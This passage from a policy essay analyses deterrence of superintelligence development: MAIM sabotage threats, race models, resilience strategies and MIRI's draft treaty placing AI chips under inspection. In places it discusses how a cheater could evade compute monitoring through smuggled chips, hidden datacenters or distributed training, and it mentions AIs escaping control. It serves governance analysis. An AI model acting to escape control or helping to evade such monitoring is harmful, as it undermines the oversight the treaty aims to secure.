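Leaders do not calculate like this. Abecassis thinks they might be more cautious than the model predicts, because a high chance of wasting a vast investment could deter those who are averse to risk even when the expected gain is positive. But he also thinks a government that depends on private companies for its AI might let them continue for fear of ruining its own chance to win.

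### Would a state carry out the threat?

The threat of retaliation could also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government that feared American superintelligence might prefer the risk of domination to the risk of nuclear war. Missiles would be more dangerous than a cyberattack. Delaney notes that American commanders apparently could not tell whether an approaching Chinese long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead.

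A racing state could exploit this caution. Wildeford and Delaney sketch a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its datacenters and hides its progress. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination. The defender of MAIM who commented on their article calls the promise of retaliation "effective hardening" and accepts that it is a plausible but destabilising way around MAIM. If both governments made their threats at once, each would rely on the other to back down.

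Custom is a further obstacle, because bombing another country's datacenter would be an extraordinary act of aggression against what is now an ordinary commercial activity, training an AI. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself unilateral and coercive, and that stopping one is self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand superintelligence. They add that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little encouragement, because their job is already to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

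That is persuasive for espionage and mild cyberattacks, but it hardly applies to missile strikes, which presidents and party leaders would have to order. Beginning with mild sabotage might narrow the gap, as Abecassis concedes, because each step shows a bit more determination. But developers can most easily recover from the mild steps, so the attacks that states are most willing to make probably wouldn't stop a well-funded project.

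A government also needs to believe that it is about to be dominated. Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons it might not be. China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and progress might stay gradual enough to keep the gap small. China might also steal what it could not build. And a nuclear power could probably protect its arsenal well enough to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

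A rival's perceptions could matter more than the technical facts. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider it far from clear that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, but a rival might attack because it believed it would. The rival might also overestimate the American government's control over private AI companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, maker of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to the power of the American state.

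### Would the threat provoke early or mistaken attacks?

The arguments so far suggest that MAIM might be too weak. The RAND commentary also warned of the opposite problem, that it might lead states to attack too soon. Since nobody could be sure when a rival's AI had become dangerous, each side would watch the other with almost paranoid intensity. The commentary warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" (quoted by Mazarr).

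Uncertain intelligence makes false alarms likely even when the spies are good. Suppose a state watches 1,000 AI projects over the years, and 20 of them really are attempts at recursion. Its spies correctly flag 90% of the attempts and wrongly flag 5% of the ordinary projects. These are invented figures, but they would produce

0.90 × 20 = 18 correct alarms

0.05 × 980 = 49 false alarms

Nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false. A state could reduce that share by waiting for more evidence, but during a recursion every week of waiting lets the rival advance.

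Mazarr adds that the racing state may be able to block an attack if it gets a superintelligence working first. A state that knows this will also hurry to finish, and its rival will want to strike sooner.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and compare themselves with the analysts who described MAD without wanting nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say their critics really object to the race to superintelligence, which would frighten states into attacking even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' best models. They think agreed escalation ladders and inspections make this less likely.

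MAIM did not create the incentive to attack, and the measures proposed with it could make mistakes less harmful, since a false alarm that leads to a few hours without power is much less serious than one that leads to a missile strike. But publicly treating some training runs as grounds for sabotage may also make governments more willing to attack, and keeping datacenters vulnerable gives them easier targets. Whether MAIM would reduce the overall danger depends on the inspections, which would take time to negotiate, while the threats would be there from the start.

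A crisis over something other than AI would make misjudgement more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a confrontation over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Delaney thinks that if China and the United States were already fighting there, attacks on datacenters in America would seem less extreme.

### Delaney's 25% estimate

Delaney's review puts rough probabilities on three steps, with the United States in the lead and China as the possible saboteur:

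| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China's leaders come to expect that an American superintelligence, with no foreign equal, would remove them from power or end China's status as a great power | 0.7 |
| If so, China's attacks set American AI back by half a year or longer | 0.6 |
| If both happen, the United States gives way instead of risking a world war | 0.6 |

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

So he gives MAIM about a one-in-four chance of slowing AI substantially. The figures he multiplies to get this are personal judgements. Lowering each by 0.1 would make the result 15%, and raising each by 0.1 would make it 39%.

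Delaney describes the steps as mostly independent, meaning that one happening does not change the chance of another. They clearly are not. He acknowledges himself that China is likelier to attack if it expects the Americans to give way. But the multiplication does not require independence, because he estimates the second probability on the assumption that the first step has happened, and the third on the assumption that both have. The rule

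P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

holds however closely the events are connected. The real difficulty is to keep the assumptions in mind while guessing. A China that is willing to attack the United States is probably unusually determined, for example, which should raise the chance that the Americans give way.

The second step is more problematic because it counts only delays caused by actual attacks. If the American government foresaw sabotage and never started racing, China would have no reason to attack, and the second step would not happen even though deterrence had worked. Delaney's overall conclusion does include slowdowns from threats alone, so his figures may understate the chance that deterrence succeeds without an attack. In the history of preventive attack, states usually had to act rather than just threaten, which suggests that the understatement is modest.

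A reader of the review instead estimated a 90% chance that China would be worried enough, a 95% chance that it would use mild sabotage, and a 70% chance that the United States would not escalate severely, which multiply to about 60%. Most of the difference comes from the 95%, which covers persistent hacking whether or not it delays anything by six months. The reader gave direct strikes only a 20% chance, which lowers the product to about 13%, and expected mild sabotage to go on for a few years while both countries kept making progress. Another reader thought Delaney's 70% was too high, because senior party officials are unlikely to be confident about something so strange and Chinese technology executives will always tell them that the country is close behind.

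### Formal models of the race

Economists and game theorists have studied the race itself more than sabotage. A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They conclude that the incentives will favour speed until governments design ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. Mutual restraint becomes stable if the expected harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first, because then a state that trusts the other to hold back has no reason to race.

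*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker result for a race that is already under way. Two states must decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI. If the AI is safe, the first to deploy takes the whole prize. If it is not, both suffer the same catastrophe. So

value of deploying first = chance it is safe × prize − chance it is unsafe × catastrophe − cost

value of letting the rival deploy = −chance it is unsafe × catastrophe

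The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state does better by deploying first whenever the prize exceeds the cost divided by the chance of safety.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of safety is 50%, the cost is 10 and the catastrophe's harm is 1,000. A state prefers to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 20, but it expects a net gain from deploying only if the prize is worth more than 1,020. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where each state deploys an AI that it expects to do more harm than good. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the upper limit rises to 10,020 but the lower one stays at 20, so the greater danger widens the region without deterring any state.

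A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to go first, since it believes the world is safer if it does. According to the paper, sharing the prize can close the suicide region, but with the numbers above, the state that came second would have to receive about 49.5% of the prize. Private liability for the damage would also help, although nobody could collect compensation after an existential catastrophe.

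The two models differ mainly in what a state can expect from its rival. In the RAND report, a state that holds back can persuade its rival to do the same, whereas *Strategic Preemption* assumes the rival will deploy regardless, so waiting doesn't protect anyone. That assumption is too pessimistic if states can stop each other. The model leaves out sabotage, which would give the waiting state a third choice besides deploying first or letting its rival deploy. It therefore shows why a state might want to sabotage a rival, but not whether the threat would deter one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses another mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

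Barnett and Scher identify what a mathematical model of sabotage would need to include, though they do not build one. Stability depends on how much states can see of each other's projects, how well they can disrupt them, and how long a project takes to break out. States can change all three. They could admit inspectors, or make a breakout take longer by dismantling datacenters and deleting the most capable models. The more of this they did, the more the arrangement would resemble a treaty.

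### Resilience instead of vulnerability

Mazarr wants nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires. He thinks superintelligence will emerge in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and that turning scientific discoveries into usable weapons and products will take years. There would then be no single moment when one country could seize control, so its rivals would have no good time to attack. He expects a growing series of separate dangers, such as AI-designed pathogens, attacks on infrastructure and AIs that escape control.

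His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would gather as much intelligence as possible about AI abroad and about emerging dangers. It would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make itself hard to hurt by dispersing, concealing and defending its AI infrastructure and by preparing hospitals, power companies and the public to cope with disruption.

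Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because MAIM depends on making successful first strikes possible. He wants each country to be confident that it could survive an AI-assisted attack and hit back. This extends Wohlstetter's second-strike requirement to a wider range of weapons and to society as a whole.

Two of his RAND colleagues, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), develop a similar idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which also draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. They would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster however AI develops and keep as many long-term options open as possible, not to win the race or slow it.

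Resilience has the practical advantage that a country can begin without anyone else's consent. Better protected power grids and hospitals would be useful whether or not superintelligence was near. Protecting datacenters is more contentious. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would cause panic. Mazarr's own plan contains this tension, because if the United States and China both conceal their projects, neither can have the excellent intelligence about the other that he considers essential.

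The larger disagreement is about speed. If progress is gradual and uneven, rivals have time to respond to each new weapon, and threatening war over a training run would be reckless. But hardened datacenters will do little for the country that is behind if recursive self-improvement gives its rival an overwhelming lead within months. Mazarr accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change leaders' calculations, but thinks it unlikely. Resilience also would not prevent companies from rushing into superintelligence for commercial reasons. Barnett and Scher think that danger would remain even if governments no longer feared each other. Mazarr includes work on AI control, but no limit on what companies may build.

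### Promises of restraint

A promise not to exploit superintelligence would have to hold even after it became easy to break. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if it could.

Governments usually make promises believable by attaching a penalty to breaking them. For example, a president might make a commitment in public and lose face by breaking it. Patell and Guest identify two problems with this. In the power shift problem, penalties that matter today may become trivial to a country with overwhelming power, so an aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it had superintelligence, and then break its word. In the type shift problem, the present government may be sincere, but it may change its mind once domination becomes possible, or its successors may not be sincere. American voters also might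 not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

The task is easier if rivals are unsure how much danger they are in. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence would allow domination, a 50% chance that the United States will get there alone, and a 40% chance that it would then threaten China's survival:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10

In this hypothetical case, halving the last figure cuts the total danger to 5%, which might be low enough that China would rather accept it than risk a nuclear war. The reassurance also doesn't have to last forever, since China might eventually catch up. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how American AIs behave. They also discuss more speculative measures that would make it hard or impossible for the United States to use its advantage in this way.

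Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss promises of good behaviour, and Patell and Guest object that they ignore the possibility of building trust deliberately. The objection is reasonable if a government mainly fears domination. But no promise of good behaviour would reassure a government that expected the Americans to lose control of their AI.

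## 2023 to November 2025: treaties that bring AI chips under monitoring

A government that expects any superintelligence to escape control needs everyone to stop trying to build one, and no country can achieve that by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

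### The proposals of 2023

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for Time he proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computation anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wrote, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war between nations less than a violation of the ban.

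Yudkowsky gave no figure for the cap and did not explain how inspections would work. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a treaty text with numerical limits. States would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The ban covered possession and use as well as development, so taken literally it would have outlawed GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, but Miotti left it to later negotiations to create an agency that would check these reports. States would settle disputes peacefully and report suspected violators to the United Nations Security Council. The United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions, so the treaty had no obvious way to stop either of them.

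### The draft agreement of November 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website carried *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft would have set up a central International Superintelligence Agency to carry out inspections. Two months later Scher and colleagues published a revised version, which they call an agreement. One of those colleagues, David Abecassis, had argued in April that states should draw their red lines at the production and concentration of chips.

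The revised draft gives most of the checking to the United States and China, which already have large intelligence services. The two countries form an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and can admit more members. A small office, the Coalition Technical Body, collects declarations, coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the rules. In an emergency, its director can immediately change the limits on chips, training and research, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

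### Finding and consolidating existing chips

Article V covers any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, if they are in one place or have fast enough connections to work together. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would count. Each state has 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory and place them in facilities it has declared to the technical body. It then updates its register every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

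Most large datacenters would stay where they are and keep running. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

An appendix sets out a timetable that starts with the largest clusters. The training times below assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration |
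|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

The targets roughly follow the third column, so officials would register most clusters at about the time those clusters could first complete a forbidden run. The very largest could finish one within hours, but intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. The appendix allows up to two years to register the smallest clusters, but Article V sets a 120-day deadline for all of them. The appendix looks more realistic, and unless negotiators changed the article, most large countries would probably be in breach by the fifth month.

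Owners would first have to report their clusters, and officials would compare these reports with the sales records of chip makers and server companies. Satellites can spot sites with more than about 10,000 H100s by their size, heat and electrical substations. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which draw similar amounts of power, to make sure nobody has turned one into a datacenter. To find smaller clusters, states would use police work such as sting operations against smugglers. They could also buy chips from their owners or offer subsidised electricity to those who bring chips in.

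A government that wants to cheat could leave chips off its officials' registers. The United States and China would therefore each verify compliance independently and receive everything the technical body learns. They could interview people who build and maintain datacenters, and all members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

### New chips and monitored use

Under Article VI, inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any plant they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. This is feasible because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. China's own chip industry is growing, however, so production may not stay this concentrated. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because China claims it. Taiwan already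 accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

Countries have a reason to join because members can normally buy chips from each other, while non-members can expect a refusal. The whole Executive Council must consent to any sale of chip-making equipment, because a country might otherwise join, build up a chip industry and leave. The Council may also limit how many chips the world makes each year.

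Article VII covers how the chips are used. Owners may keep running existing AI models for customers, so inspectors must be able to distinguish this from training a new one. Training requires the chips to exchange much more data, so slow cables between them would make large training runs impractical while still allowing ordinary use. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and repeat some of the operator's declared work to check whether the results match. If no available method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

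Military and intelligence datacenters could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring. Neither country would probably sign without such an exception, but it weakens the checks at the sites where a government could most easily hide a project.

### The limits on training

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must disclose the code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the technical body can pause it later. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are not supervised. The technical body can make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

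By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many are free to download, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable, and the draft lets people keep them. But it bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

The limit of 16 unmonitored chips fits these figures. At half of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, a cluster of that size performs

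16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second

and it therefore needs

10^22 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days to reach the lower threshold

10^24 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 126 million seconds ≈ 4 years to reach the upper one.

An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which halves these times and gives the figures in the table. At either speed, the owner of 16 chips could secretly reach the lower threshold, but reaching the upper one would take an extremely long time.

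The upper threshold is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much computation. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that limiting models' abilities would be better in principle, but developers can measure abilities only after training, when it may be too late. MIRI admits that the figure is a gamble, since nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence requires. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard. This supports a cautious limit if superintelligence may be close, but people who expect it to require thousands of times more computation than today's models will think the draft gives up a great deal for little safety.

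A training limit also doesn't stop people from running existing models for longer or in more copies. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing AIs were probably not yet good enough at research for this to matter much, and warned that controls on running models would have to be more intrusive. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so a treaty adopted in 2027 would probably need some of those controls.

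### How better methods erode the limits

If better methods divide the computation needed for a given ability by r each year, then

computation needed after t years = computation needed today ÷ r^t

Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the upper threshold and 50,000 times the lower one. Setting r^t equal to 500 or 50,000 shows how long it would take before a developer could match Grok 4 within each:

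| Yearly improvement (r) | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 16-fold | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which comes from data for 2012 to 2023. A month after their draft appeared, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16-fold to 60-fold improvement a year for 2023 to 2025 and predicted about 20-fold for the following year, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold. One commenter thought numbers near the lower end were reasonable for the falling cost of benchmark scores but overstated the progress in algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several other estimates of about threefold or fourfold. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the true rate could be tenfold or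 more, and a change in statistical assumptions can shift some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

The higher estimates describe how quickly developers learn to match an earlier model with less compute. There is no superintelligence to copy yet, so the lower estimates may be a better guide to the greatest danger. But the higher ones matter if a cheater wants to match the best existing models with hidden chips, and they matter for the period before the treaty begins. MIRI assumed the agreement would take one or two years to enter into force. After two years of 20-fold annual improvement, developers could do as much with the 10^24 limit as they could with 400 times that compute when Scher and colleagues chose it, which is almost enough to match Grok 4 on the treaty's first day.

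### Restricted research

If research continued freely, governments would have to lower the limits every year and eventually monitor home computers, so Article VIII restricts research too. The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body decides which of this research may continue under supervision and which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing diseases, remains unrestricted.

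Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but think these are necessary partly because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. According to Epoch AI, however, much of the recent progress may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. The draft's definition of training methods includes selecting and generating data, but companies also collect and clean data for many harmless reasons, so inspectors would struggle to tell restricted work from harmless work.

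To enforce the restrictions, Article IX has each country set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, check where they work, and place auditors in former AI companies. The leading developers have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are essential, so the key people would be fairly easy to track. But a few unknown researchers with ordinary computers would leave little evidence, and Scher and colleagues admit that such small efforts are harder to detect. These restrictions are probably the least enforceable part of the draft.

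### Inspections, disputes and Protective Actions

A country that suspects a violation can demand an explanation under Article XI. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the accused then has 24 hours to open the site. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

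The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. Each would have to rely on its own spies to catch the other breaking the agreement. An American refusal to let inspectors in would still be informative, and China could respond by treating the agreement as broken. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes against it.

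If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions, which are forcible measures against a project that could lead to superintelligence. Article XII allows any member to take Protective Actions without the Council's permission when there is credible evidence that a state or private group is breaking the limits or is about to. Both members and non-members can be targets. Except in an emergency, the member must first try trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips, or destroy them in a military attack.

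The article also sets rules for the attacker:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must spare civilians where practical.
- The attacker may not annex territory or try to replace the government.
- It must publish a statement that identifies the target and the conditions for ending the attack.
- It must stop once the threat has gone.

Members promise not to treat an attack that follows these rules as aggression, and not to retaliate. The Council reviews every attack afterwards.

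These rules could help a government recognise that a raid on a datacenter is a limited act. MAIM relies on informal signals for this. The rules also give a clear reason for the raid, because a FLOP limit is a much clearer red line than an intelligence recursion, and Article II treats any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

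The rules are less useful for restraining the attacker or the victim. If the attacker is the United States or China, it can veto any finding against itself. A nuclear power also seems unlikely to accept the bombing of its datacenters just because it had promised not to retaliate, and a non-member would have made no such promise.

Leaving the agreement would be difficult too. A country must give 12 months' notice, compared with six for the ABM Treaty, and must hand over or disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it leaves. It can still be attacked afterwards if it works towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such terms are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

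### Hidden datacenters, smuggled chips and untested monitoring

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find datacenters with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about datacenters with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. The public evidence is consistent with these estimates. Epoch AI can track giant sites from space, but its database left out most of the world's AI computing capacity when it launched. Governments have much better information, especially about companies on their own territory.

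Smuggling is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If officials recovered 99% of the lower number, the remaining 1,000 chips could pass the 10^24 limit in 12 days but would need about 16 years to repeat the Grok 4 run. If officials recovered only 90%, the remaining 10,000 chips could repeat it in about 19 months. Some hidden chips are therefore tolerable at first, but they become more dangerous as training methods improve. However, AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, and a cheater could not easily replace them once inspectors were tracking new production.

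A cheater could also spread chips among many ordinary buildings and connect them over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that such an operation is very unlikely to stay secret, partly because inspecting one site may turn up evidence that leads to the others. This conclusion is more convincing if the cheater is a private group than if it is a government, because a government controls its own police and network companies and can refuse the inspection if it sits on the Executive Council.

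The technology for checking what chips are doing is still immature. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring features built into the chips would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate. During 2026 MIRI published exploratory projects on limiting the connections between chips, on secure areas inside processors, and on defences against side channels, which are unintended ways for information to leak out of a datacenter. For now, inspectors would have to live at the sites or make sure the chips were off. Both methods work with existing technology, so the treaty would still be possible without better ones, but it would be more expensive and intrusive.

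### Cost, authoritarianism and political will

Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, hurt the industry and its investors, and end the American lead. They think a 10% chance of extinction justifies this, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries require strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) notes that the Second World War, at its peak, cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output, and expects a halt to cost far less. The argument depends almost entirely on the estimated chance of extinction. If that chance were one in a million, the same reasoning would count against the treaty.

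They also reject several less demanding plans. Tracking only new chips would leave the existing ones available for a secret project. Waiting until AI looked more dangerous would mean relying on forecasts that nobody can make well, and more countries might have built secret datacenters by then. Better defences would reduce some risks, but an attacker could strike before the defences were ready, and some AI-designed weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may always be easier to use than to stop.

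Another objection is that governments could abuse the power to watch researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and propose joint international control, narrow legal powers and openness about how governments use them. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. This argument is in slight tension with their view that nobody knows how to build a controllable one. The surveillance would also begin immediately, while the concentration of power is a forecast. Still, they are right that a race run by a few companies and governments offers little protection against tyranny.

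Scher and colleagues describe a gradual path to a treaty, though they do not claim that governments are ready to sign one. The United States and China first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on essential services. The two countries then set up direct communication channels, tell each other in confidence where their datacenters are, and give notice of large training runs, before later agreeing to binding limits. MIRI's *Summary* adds that a crisis, a near miss or a popular movement could change opinion quickly. The early steps require little and would be useful even if no ban followed. But methods improve and chips spread with every year spent on these steps, which by MIRI's account makes the ban harder to enforce.

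### Ancestry of the draft

The draft shares most of the features of the 1946 plan for international control:

| Feature of the 1946 plan | The November 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Controls a scarce physical input | Yes, AI chips |
| Bans activities whatever their purpose | Yes, training above a limit and some research |
| International body owns or runs the activities | No |
| Limits facilities so that others have time to respond | Partly, through consolidation and possible limits on chip production |
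| Relies on member states to stop violators | Yes, with explicit permission to attack |
| Takes effect in stages | Yes, with transparency first and binding limits later |

Companies would keep their datacenters under the draft, which makes it closer to the system of national ownership and inspection that Barnard and colleagues rejected. The draft would also give the United States and China vetoes, whereas the Baruch Plan proposed having no veto.

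The ban on large training runs partly answers Barnard and colleagues' worry that inspectors would have to guess an owner's intentions, because it applies whatever the run's purpose. But the same chips can be used lawfully to run an old model and unlawfully to train a new one, so inspectors still have to watch permitted activity closely. Barnard and colleagues proposed in 1946 that an international agency do the dangerous work itself. The MIRI draft instead forbids everyone from doing such work, so no agency has to do it, but no international staff would learn the technology by using it.

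Controlling chips is also less dependable than controlling uranium. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb of a given design, but the number of chips needed for a given AI keeps falling. The 1946 plan would have spread dangerous nuclear plants among countries, whereas the draft leaves most large datacenters where they are, and the United States has far more of them than any other country.

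The methods of verification mostly come from later treaties. The draft follows the NPT in letting countries use a dangerous technology under inspection. The precedent for monitoring factories is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. For 13 years, its inspectors could wait outside factories and weigh the lorries that came out. START, the 1991 treaty that cut both countries' long-range nuclear arsenals, is the model for exchanging site plans and technical data. The challenge inspections and the deadlines for explanations come from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

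These precedents have limits. The NPT recognises five nuclear powers and asks everyone else to abstain, while the draft would stop the leading countries too. It has also failed in four cases, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left, and Scher and colleagues think even one failure with superintelligence would be too many. An INF inspector could learn a lot by weighing a lorry, but a datacenter looks much the same from outside whether it is answering questions or training a new model. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show only that states can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work. Scher makes a similar point in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

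Protective Actions draw on a different kind of precedent, attacks meant to keep a state from acquiring or rebuilding dangerous weapons. For Article XII, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors, and the June 2025 attacks on Iran. Iran is an awkward precedent because the bombing ended inspections at the sites it hit, and the MIRI draft depends on inspections.

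The draft therefore follows the 1946 plan in its aim and basic design. But it replaces international ownership with the verification methods of later arms control, and adds the threat of preventive attack that the American board left out of its report.

MIRI prefers to compare the agreement to a defensive coalition. *The Coalition* gives seven examples of rivals who fought a common enemy, including the Soviet Union and the Western Allies against Hitler, and the Chinese Communists and Nationalists against Japan. These allies made enormous sacrifices without trusting each other. MIRI also argues that deterrence alone would fail because some people want superintelligence too badly to be deterred, so the coalition has to make building it impossible. In their own notes on Article XII, however, Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". The two positions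 are compatible if chip controls stop those who cannot be deterred and the threat of force deters the rest.

The comparison explains better than the arms-control precedents why the United States and China might cooperate at all. It is a poor guide to how they would cooperate. Hitler was already invading his neighbours when the Allies joined forces, and none of them was supplying his army. Superintelligence, by contrast, is still a forecast, and the proposed leaders of the coalition are the countries whose companies are trying to build it. The halt might also have to last for decades, while the longest-lasting alliance among MIRI's examples held for ten years.

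## 2026: crisis games and the conduct of the United States and China

No state has signed a treaty to put AI chips under inspection, and no government appears to have openly threatened to sabotage a rival's training run. Evidence about how leaders would behave in a crisis over superintelligence comes partly from exercises in which people play officials and partly from what the American and Chinese governments did in 2026.

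### Exercises set in an AI crisis

RAND has held a series of exercises called Day After AGI. Participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president. They discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, then recommend a course of action.

Predd, Chessen and Smith report in *Infinite Potential* (2025) that players' advice in the Two Moonshots exercise depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond to an AGI, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to cut short its normal procedures.

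This supports one assumption behind MAIM, that belief in a decisive lead makes officials willing to take risks. But it suggests that a rival would struggle to predict the American response, since it could depend on which officials won an argument about a definition. A government that skips its usual procedures is also more likely to act on a false alarm.

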